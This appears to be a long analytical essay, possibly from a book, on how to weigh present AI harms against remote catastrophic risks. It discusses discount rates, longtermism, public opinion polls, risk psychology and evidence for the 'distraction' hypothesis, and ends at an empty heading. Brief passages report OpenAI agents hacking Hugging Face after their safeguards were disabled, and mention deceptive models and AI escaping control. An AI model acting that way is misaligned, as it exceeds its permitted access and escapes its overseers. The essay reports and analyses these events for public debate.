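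Surveys give mixed evidence about whether most people think later harms count for less. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick that Lloyd discusses, the median respondent thought that a programme would have to save 324 lives a century from now to be as good as one that saved 100 lives this year, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 percent a year. Yet 64 percent said that a death from pollution next year and one in 100 years were equally bad. Lloyd suggests that people can, without contradiction, think both deaths equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. Frederick worried that asking people to compare the two dates could itself suggest that they ought to discount.

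### What people owe to present victims

People who want to put present harms first often argue that present victims have claims that possible future victims lack. They seldom mention a discount rate.

One way to defend giving priority to present victims, who can be identified, is to compare people's claims one at a time. In the charity example, each of the 1,000 people will die without help, while each of the world's 8 billion people would gain only a 1 in 8 million better chance of surviving. Each of the 1,000 therefore has a much stronger claim than anyone among the 8 billion. But a government that always reasoned this way would spend its whole mining budget on rescuing one trapped miner and nothing on supports that would save fifty unknown miners next year, even though those fifty will also be identifiable once the roof collapses.

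Many present victims were also badly off to begin with. Prioritarians, as Greaves explains, hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. On that view, protecting poor families from false accusations of benefit fraud does more good than sparing richer people the same loss later. This is a strong reason to take such harms seriously, but it depends on how badly off people are, not on when they live.

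Often somebody has also wronged the victims. The Dutch tax authority owed parents compensation because it had helped to cause their debts. A driver who injures a cyclist can't refuse to pay by arguing that the money would do more good in asteroid research. Such claims don't depend on an expected value calculation, but they are claims against whoever did the damage. Companies and courts therefore have a strong reason to put things right, while a researcher who had no part in the harm has a much weaker reason to switch to working on it.

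Timnit Gebru objects that claims of this kind misplace the blame. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, quote her complaint that talk of powerful AI "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool".

Responsibility is also a reason to care about future harms. Tarsney argues that a state's duty not to cause disasters doesn't weaken with distance, though its duty to provide disaster relief may. He is writing about climate change, but a company that knowingly built a system likely to kill people in 2050 would also wrong those people, even though nobody can yet say who they are.

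### Longtermism and its critics

Longtermists hold that improving the long-term future is one of the most important moral tasks of our time. They generally reject pure time preference, the view that a harm counts for less just because it comes later. Many of them also argue that preventing extinction is especially important because so many people could live in the future.

Mammal species typically last about a million years, and ours is roughly 300,000 years old. If humanity survived for another 700,000 years at the current rate of about 130 million births a year, some 90 trillion more people would be born. If each of those lives counts as much as a life today, the charity would break even by lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 90 billion. It would need to lower the risk by 1 in 8 million if it counted only people now alive.

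This argument works only if the rate of pure time preference is very close to zero. At 1 percent a year, those 90 trillion future lives would count for about as much as 13 billion lives today, and at 3 percent, about 4 billion.

Another reason some people reject longtermism is that they think nobody suffers by never being born. Tarsney points out that caring only about people who already exist differs from discounting, because people born in 100 years and people born in 200 years both get no weight. Parfit warned against always favouring existing people. In a passage quoted in *Chasing Infinities*, he imagines each generation sparing itself some harm but causing greater harm to the next, until together they "wreck the Earth".

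Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published a well-known attack on longtermism, "The TESCREAL Bundle", in 2024. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, the last of which is longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' ideas partly to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that promises of a glorious future for humanity help AI companies excuse the harm they do now. They would prefer companies to build narrow-purpose systems, which engineers can test properly. Torres has also often quoted Nick Beckstead's suggestion, in his 2013 doctoral thesis, that saving a life in a rich country may matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country, because richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers.

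The history of an idea doesn't show that it is false, but the worry that this one could be used to excuse harm is serious. If 90 trillion future lives are at stake, almost any harm to people now alive can look small, and someone building a dangerous system can describe it as a step towards that future. Longtermists can reply that the same lives are an even stronger reason not to build it carelessly.

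Gwagwa and Mollema, both at Utrecht University, object that rich countries' fears dominate the discussion. They quote Mollema's earlier criticism of wealthy people concerned with existential risk for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". They argue that disinformation, which has already caused trouble in Kenya, does more damage in poorer countries because regulation and technical defences are weaker there. They accept that existential risks should not be downplayed entirely, but they want any global agreement to be based on the probability and consequences of the feared harms, not on who fears them.

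One reply is that a global catastrophe would also kill people in poorer countries. More than four fifths of humanity live in developing countries, so most of the dead would probably be there. If weak defences make disinformation more damaging in Nairobi than in Amsterdam, they would probably make a pandemic designed with AI more damaging there too. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only the rich have reason to fear a catastrophe, but it doesn't address the complaint that people in poorer countries have too little say over which risks get priority.

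### If the danger is only years away

People can care about a catastrophe that may happen within the lifetimes of most people now alive without accepting longtermism. The break-even figure of 1 in 8 million left out future generations. If the catastrophe would come in 2040, Ege Erdil's median date for full automation, a discount rate of 3 percent would reduce its weight by about a third. To break even, the charity would then have to lower the risk by about 1 in 5.3 million. This change is small compared with the uncertainty about what a safety grant achieves, which could easily be a factor of a hundred.

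Many of the people harmed by AI systems already in use would also be victims of later AI harms. A girl who was five when the Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded money from her parents in 2015 will be 30 in 2040. Concern for people who are already disadvantaged is therefore a reason to protect her from both kinds of harm.

If AI could cause a catastrophe soon, much of the disagreement about how to weigh later harms disappears. A critic could reject longtermism, discount future harms by 3 percent a year, care only about people now alive, and still have good reason to worry about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in 2040. To give that danger a low priority, the critic would have to argue that its probability is much lower than 5 percent, that nobody knows how to reduce it, or that helping present victims comes first regardless of how the expected harms compare.

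Andrew Ng said in 2015 that an evil AI might be hundreds of years away. If he was right, the weight given to its harms depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3 percent a year, a death in 300 years counts about one seven-thousandth as much as a death today. If deaths aren't discounted merely for coming later, it counts the same, apart from any doubt about whether it will happen.

Thorstad points out that the case for longtermism depends partly on arguments about AI risk. Many longtermists consider AI the leading source of existential risk this century, so if those arguments are weak, other causes such as poverty and global health become relatively more attractive.

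Longtermism still affects how much people should be willing to give up. The imagined pause that led to a million deaths had to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 8,000 to save as many lives, on average, as it lost. If 90 trillion future lives also count, a reduction of 1 in 90 million would be enough. A longtermist might therefore support a very long pause that someone concerned only with people now alive would oppose, even if they agreed exactly about the risk.

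Someone who counts only people now alive would consider an AI disaster that killed half of humanity about half as bad as extinction. A longtermist would consider it far less than half as bad, provided the survivors could rebuild.

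## Which AI risks do people worry about most, and why?

People have opinions about which AI risks are worst, though few use a discount rate or an expected value calculation to form them. Governments pay attention to these opinions. Pollsters have recorded many of them, but the results depend a good deal on how the pollster words the question.

### The polls of autumn 2026

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, 73 percent of American adults were very concerned (38 percent) or somewhat concerned (35 percent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which of two dangers concerned them more, 52 percent chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33 percent chose "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity".

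The question is about who does the harm, not when, so the results don't show that most people put present harms first. The first answer covers some remote risks, such as a cult using a future model to design a pathogen, and the second covers some harms that have already happened, such as the agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

Other polls that season had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre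 NORC in which 64 percent thought AI was developing "too fast" and 8 percent "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect the country's workers. So most people give priority to both a remote risk and a nearer one when a poll allows it.

In April 2023, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned has risen since then from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns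 are rising quickly* (2026) adds that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans consider AI's risks very serious.

Some other studies found little political divide. The Annenberg Public Policy Center described concern about AI as bipartisan, and Clearer Thinking, which studied 16 worries about AI, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. Perhaps politics affects worry about extinction more than worry about AI's other effects, or perhaps the divide is new. President Trump has opposed slowing AI, which may have influenced people who trust him.

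In Britain, an earlier YouGov poll of 1,287 adults found that 75 percent were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the warnings of September 2026. British people also worry about nearer harms. When the Office for National Statistics (2026) asked people in June how AI might negatively affect them, 81 percent mentioned difficulty telling whether news is fake, 77 percent the use of their personal data without consent, and 63 percent a greater chance of cybercrime. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten were worried about AI's economic effects.

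General unease about AI has not risen steadily. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026, and 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, the same share as in the summer of 2023. That share had jumped from 38 percent in the eight months before summer 2023, around the time of ChatGPT's release. The latest survey came before the warnings of September, so it can't show whether they caused another jump.

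### How the question changes the ranking

On 14 April 2023, eleven days after YouGov's poll, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how worried they were and how likely they thought extinction was. Three years later, the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and which political issues mattered most to them. About a quarter thought extinction was likely. The table shows how much the share of people who seem worried about extinction shrinks as the question becomes more demanding.

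| What the pollster asked about | Poll | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Concern that AI will end the human race | YouGov, 2023 | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Likelihood of extinction from AI within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Likelihood of extinction from AI within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 9% at least moderately likely |
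| Most important political issues | The Argument, 2026 | 6% put AI in their top two |
| Single most likely cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 4% chose AI |

Some of the difference comes from the dates, since people had seen much less of AI in 2023. But the answers don't contradict one another. A homeowner can think a fire is unlikely and still be concerned enough to buy insurance. Similarly, people who say they are "concerned" about a disaster may think it is probable or only that it would be terrible. The wording also differs, since Quinnipiac asked what AI could do and YouGov asked what it will do.

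AI also looks less alarming when people compare it with other dangers. When YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70 percent thought the same of nuclear weapons, 67 percent of a world war and 62 percent of an act of God.

The same happens when people rate familiar harms alongside extinction. When YouGov asked Americans about technology in general in another survey, 41 percent were concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 84 percent were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation, 83 percent about privacy and 79 percent about children's development. Oddly, the 41 percent is lower than the 46 percent who were concerned in 2023 that AI would end the human race, although anyone who fears this of AI should also fear it of technology in general. The samples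 and dates differ, but perhaps people worry more when a question names a particular danger.

So a headline that most people fear extinction from AI and a headline that hardly anyone does could both be accurate. The forced choices and side-by-side ratings are more useful than a single question about concern for comparing present harms with remote risks, and in those, familiar harms usually come first. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which test the distraction hypothesis, people also rated present harms as more worrying.

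### Why some dangers seem bigger than others

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge risks, mostly risks other than AI. Several of their findings could help explain the polls, though they don't all lead to the same conclusion.

In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman played people a recorded list of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Most listeners thought it contained more women. They explained this by the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. This tendency should lower concern about remote AI risks, which have no real examples yet, and raise concern about harms that make the news. Films such as *The Terminator* complicate this by providing vivid examples of events that have never happened.

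*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) looked at what people search for online. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This evidence is only suggestive, because searches show what made people curious rather than how likely they thought either kind of harm was.

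Dread and unfamiliarity should make people worry more about remote AI risks. In 1987 the psychologist Paul Slovic described surveys in which people had ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. Slovic found that two qualities explained much of how people saw such hazards. One was dread, which people felt about hazards that seemed uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. The other was unfamiliarity, which was greater for hazards that seemed new, hard to observe or slow to take effect. Dread better predicted how risky people thought something was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. A superintelligence that escapes human control would score high on both, so people may fear it more than its probability alone would justify.

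Two surveys count against the simplest version of the idea that unfamiliarity is the main cause of this fear, which predicts that people who use AI a lot should be less afraid. In the poll about nine causes of extinction, YouGov found that 63 percent of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI in August 2026, almost the same as the 50 percent of all Americans. These results are not a proper test of Slovic's idea, because someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day knows chatbots well but has never encountered a superintelligence. Heavy users may also read more news about AI.

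Psychological distance is harder to apply, because it isn't clear whether distance should raise or lower concern about AI, and we can't tell from the polls. In experiments published in 1998, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope found that students choosing an assignment to do soon cared more about how easy it was, while those choosing one for later cared more about how interesting it was. Distance seems to make people think about an event in more general terms, with fewer practical details. A distant danger may therefore feel abstract and worry people less, as many infer. But in 2002, Michael Sagristano, Trope and Liberman found that people judging bets they would play later paid more attention to the size of the prize and less to the chance of winning it. If the same holds for losses, distance could make people give more weight to a huge but improbable disaster.

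Events can also feel distant because they happen to other people. Pew Research Center found that 71 percent of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Yet Saad (2026) reports in Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that only 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. The questions differ, and some of these workers presumably expect to retire before that could happen. Still, many people seem to expect AI to take jobs other than their own.

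People are also insensitive to the number of victims. In 1997, David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When the disease it worked on killed 15,000 people a year, the median answer was 9,000. When the disease killed 290,000, the median answer was 100,000. People seemed to care about the proportion saved, so 9,000 lives counted for less when more people were dying. This should make people less concerned about the largest catastrophes than they would be if they calculated expected value, where 8 billion deaths are 8 million times as bad as 1,000.

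In a similar 2019 study, about extinction in general rather than from AI in particular, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the difference between the second and third was bigger than the difference between the first and second. A longtermist would call the majority view a serious mistake, but it need not be a bias if only people now alive count, since 80 percent of them die in the second outcome and only another 20 percent die in the third.

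People also misjudge exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose faster and faster and asked them to predict its future value. In experiments like this, two thirds of people commonly gave less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help. Suppose AI's time horizon has just gone from 20 hours to 40 in 3.6 months. Someone who expects it to gain another 20 hours every 3.6 months will predict about 107 hours a year from now, but if it keeps doubling at the same rate, it will reach about 400.

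This bias should lower concern about remote risks, and it fits Todd's finding that the general public was among the groups that most underestimated recent AI progress. But the public may have underestimated it simply because most people don't follow AI closely. And if progress slows, as Naam's data on real work suggest it might, a person who extended the trend in a straight line could be closer to the truth than one who assumed the doublings would continue.

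### Two attempts to change minds

Trippenbach and colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation and two partner organisations, openly want to mobilise the public to demand stricter rules for AI. They take existential risk seriously but suspected that talking about it was a poor way to win support. To find out what works better, they wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each completed 15 rounds in which they saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. This method prevented people from rating every message highly.

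Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk had the lowest average score and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did somewhat better among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

Each theme had only three messages, so one message could change the theme's average a lot. One mental health message was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People disliked it so much that it lowered the average. Three differently worded messages about extinction might also have done better. The method ranks messages only against each other, so even the top message might persuade hardly anyone to sign a petition. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of politics as the remedy, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

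The team attributes the poor result for existential risk partly to exponential growth bias and partly to the difficulty of relating to an event nobody has experienced. It also argues that people defend themselves against reminders of their own death. The test compared messages, so it can't show which of these explanations is right, if any. The research behind the last explanation also has problems, since a large replication project published in 2022 failed to reproduce one of its best-known experiments.

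A longer argument may work better than a single sentence. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

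The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, which makes the effect look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

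The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title and was already unusually worried. When Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about companies, the median answer was 5 percent. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure, even in an anonymous poll, to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. The result is decent evidence that a good hour of discussion can shift the views of interested newcomers, at least for the rest of the evening, but much weaker evidence about people who would never have attended.

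### From worry to votes

Neither study measured what people did afterwards. Stated fear of AI has so far affected votes much less than the polls might suggest. A month before the American elections of November 2026, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reported that inflation was the issue that mattered most to Americans. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

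People may still be telling pollsters the truth about their fears, since a voter can be sincerely afraid of nuclear war and still choose a candidate because of the rent. AI is also hard to vote on when the parties seem much the same, and Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either major party would handle it better. People do object when the issue is local. EconoTimes mentions another poll in which 72 percent opposed an AI data centre in their own community, where a local council can refuse permission for it.

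Priorities can also change fast. In a discussion of its poll, The Argument compared AI with abortion. Polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022 did not show how much the decision would hurt Republicans in that year's elections. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, one of the speakers, worried that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in the same way.

Psychology may explain why people worry about one AI risk more than another, but it can't show which worries are justified. Someone might fear burglars only because of a television drama and still live in a street where thieves have broken into half the houses. Sceptics about remote risks can attribute other people's fear of superintelligence to dread, and people who fear it can attribute the sceptics' calm to the availability bias and to misjudging exponential growth. Both explanations could be correct without changing the probability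 of a catastrophe. Nobody can correct the polls by subtracting the biases, because some raise concern, others lower it, and nobody has measured how strong each of them is for AI. People who realise that their fear of AI came from a film, or that they feel safe only because nothing terrible has happened yet, have a good reason to look at the evidence again.

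## Does concern about remote risks take attention away from present harms?

Voters can worry about extinction and deepfakes on the same day, but a newspaper has only one front page and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. The distraction hypothesis, the claim that concern about remote risks takes attention or resources from present harms, has several versions:

- public concern: people who hear about extinction worry less about bias, fraud or lost jobs;
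- news coverage: stories about future catastrophes replace stories about present harms;
- money and talent: donors and researchers who would have worked on present harms work on remote risks instead;
- legislation: lawmakers write rules for future systems and leave today's unregulated;
- corporate interest: talk of extinction helps AI companies, because it advertises how powerful their products are and persuades governments to let the companies regulate themselves.

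Concern about remote risks could reduce some kinds of attention to present harms without reducing others. For example, the public might stay just as worried about deepfakes while parliament spends its limited time on superintelligence.

### The critics of autumn 2026

The warnings by Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger in September 2026 brought the complaint back. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a mild version of it in an Axios interview reported in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026). Mollick thinks people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but he has "1,000 other things" on his mind that are already going to happen. He wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. He also wants people to discuss how AI is damaging schools and how it might improve them. He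 fears that if the panic settles on AI killing everyone, nobody will be able to talk about anything else.

The science writer Philip Ball (2026) is harsher in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. He calls for urgent laws against fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright breaches and political deepfakes. He believes Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe's point that claims like theirs can obscure real dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. Ball adds that alarm can help sell AI, since a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful.

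Ball also thinks that such talk blames the wrong party. Many journalists reported that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. In a later article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the whole debate, and that critics should challenge this framing instead of arguing over probabilities.

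Timnit Gebru sees more self-interest in the companies' warnings. In a November interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she said the warnings imply that AI will bring utopia if the companies, as the good guys, control it, and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She thinks OpenAI and Anthropic stepped up this talk because they were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she also accuses technology leaders of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls the result regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules or the regulator to serve its own interests.

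Gary Marcus thinks doomsday talk has drawn investors' money to the leading AI companies, and he puts most of the blame on the people giving the warnings. He considers the resulting concentration of power highly dangerous in itself. He also guesses that these campaigners have raised close to a billion dollars, or more, and says none of the safety work they sponsored has produced a demonstrated solution to the main problem.

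Other critics suggest that exaggerating AI's abilities directly causes present harms. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that it has encouraged people to use AI in war and health care before the technology is ready, and makes people unfamiliar with AI more likely to accept its mistakes. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that the threat of an apocalypse misdirects regulation and opposition to the industry.

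Together, these points make a better argument than the theory that companies invented the danger to hide their misdeeds. The argument holds even if everyone involved is honest and the risk is real. If editors and officials can deal with only a few AI issues at a time, and they look to one another to see which ones matter, a frightening story can crowd out a duller one, and a company can benefit without having planned it.

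### What the argument assumes

Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the argument from what critics had said in the press. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate discussions of AI policy, in which they advocate self-regulation;
- it lets AI companies frame public debate around future risks;
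- it leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether the pattern exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they see no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. They think ChatGPT more likely excited investors and frightened other people at the same time. AI executives are prominent in policy discussions, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down the risks of their products. This suggests that money and power are enough to get a company a hearing.

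Researchers found little evidence that companies steer debate towards remote AI risks. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images in February 2024, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Among politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes that year and vetoed one about catastrophic risks.

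Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept there may be some trade-offs. For example, an engineer worried about bias might spend a month cleaning a model's training data, which could do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

Their analysis shows that the critics had not proved their case, but not that the critics were wrong. One of its writers also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Some of the political examples in the analysis are out of date. Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks in 2025, and President Trump revoked a Biden order that the analysis cites as proof of official interest in present harms.

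### Three experiments on public concern

The best evidence on any version of the hypothesis is about public opinion. In 2024 Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, and registered their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't fit them to the results.

They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts: one group read only about existential risks, one only about immediate risks, and one only about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines were based on real ones, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

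| Study | Date | Participants | What people rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | AI's capability of causing each kind of outcome |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Likelihood within ten years, and impact if it happened |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | Capability, likelihood and impact |

The researchers separated likelihood from impact after Study 1 because they realised that its question about capability might mix the two.

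In Study 3, people in all four groups rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, including those who had just read five headlines about existential threats. They thought both kinds would have about the same impact if they happened, which is surprising because existential risks involve the end of humanity. Perhaps some people took the top of the scale to mean "very bad" and didn't distinguish further.

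The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability of causing existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in Study 1 and 0.12 in Study 3, though it should have fallen if the distraction hypothesis were right about public concern. The 0.12-point rise could easily be chance once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

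One result does support the critics. In Study 2, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did, as we might expect if reading about extinction makes a biased hiring program seem minor by comparison. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, meaning that a result at least this extreme would turn up about 5 percent of the time if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05, so the result narrowly misses that threshold.

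Study 3 gives a better reason to doubt the effect than that last thousandth does. It had more participants and found a rise of 0.11 points, well within the range of chance. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so this result is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as 0.42. Hoes and Gilardi also registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and if none were true, three or four would still be expected to pass an uncorrected 5 percent test. But Study 2 included British people and asked each person to rate one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while Study 3 asked Americans to rate them all. A small effect on perceived impact therefore remains possible.

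These experiments make it unlikely that a few alarming headlines cause people to stop caring about present harms. They are much weaker evidence about the other versions of the claim. Participants read the headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the public heard about extinction for weeks in September 2026. The control group also read no headlines, so the experiments did not test what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about wrongful arrests, which is what critics of news coverage fear. To test that, researchers would have to compare people who read both kinds of story with people who read the same number of stories about extinction alone.

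Arvind Narayanan, who once made the distraction argument, welcomed the paper in 2025 and said he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year before it appeared. He distinguished effects on individual opinion, which the paper studied, from effects on the groups that lobby governments, but he thought the fears about lobbying hadn't come true either.

### News coverage and public interest

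In a 2023 review on which Swoboda and colleagues partly rely, Grunewald tried to measure whether concern about remote risks was drawing attention from present harms outside the laboratory, in policy, funding, Google searches, and the social media followings of AI ethics advocates. He also looked at the history of environmentalism. Grunewald worked in AI governance, closer to the safety side, and complained that both sides were making claims nobody had checked.

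Searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" were higher after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 than before. Prominent critics such as Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender gained followers at least as fast as before. Grunewald also tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches about copyright fell by 0.3. He found no clear effect for most topics.

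He rightly calls this weak evidence. Many other events in 2023 could have affected the searches, including lawsuits by artists and the release of new models. Google searches are also a poor guide to what editors print.

Anyone who uses news stories to measure attention to present harms has to choose between the number of stories about them and their share of AI coverage. Suppose a newspaper usually runs 100 stories about AI each month, including 30 about present harms. After a scare about extinction, it runs 200, including 40 about present harms. The number has risen, but the share has dropped from 30 to 20 percent. An optimist could cite the number to argue that talk of extinction had helped, while a critic could cite the share to argue that it had drawn attention away from present harms. The number matters more to a victim who wants a reporter to cover their case, and the share probably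 matters more to a minister deciding which AI problem is most urgent.

### Money and talent

Grunewald found no sign that organisations working on present harms had more trouble raising money after the extinction warnings of 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, then $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after the warnings. The second grant was almost four times as large per year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute also rose, from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. The MacArthur Foundation had given the institute $1 million over two years in 2021, but Grunewald lists no MacArthur grant to it in 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work centred on present harms. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the warnings.

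The sums have grown since. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme covering AI's effects on work, education, democracy and culture. Earlier that year, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on remote risks, had offered about $40 million in a single round for technical safety research. Two announcements by a few large donors can't establish which field has more money overall, but the surge of concern about extinction hasn't stopped foundations from making very large commitments to other AI problems. Even if Marcus's guess of a billion dollars for the campaigners is right, it doesn't follow that others lost that amount.

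Whether safety funding takes money from AI ethics depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. Open Philanthropy also funds work on global health and farm animals. If it stopped believing in AI risk, it might well spend more on malaria treatments and no more on AI ethics. Its concern about AI would then have taken money from relieving present suffering, but not the kind that AI ethics researchers study. Gebru has made a related point about climate change. She told Duran that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and he answered that it won't kill every human but AI can.

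The trade-off is clearer for researchers' time, since a researcher can't spend the same afternoon studying deceptive models and auditing a welfare agency. Silva and Oduro found that safety research overtook ethics research at leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. But the number of ethics papers could have increased even as safety's share rose, and some of the new safety researchers would otherwise have worked on making AI more capable.

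### Laws and bills

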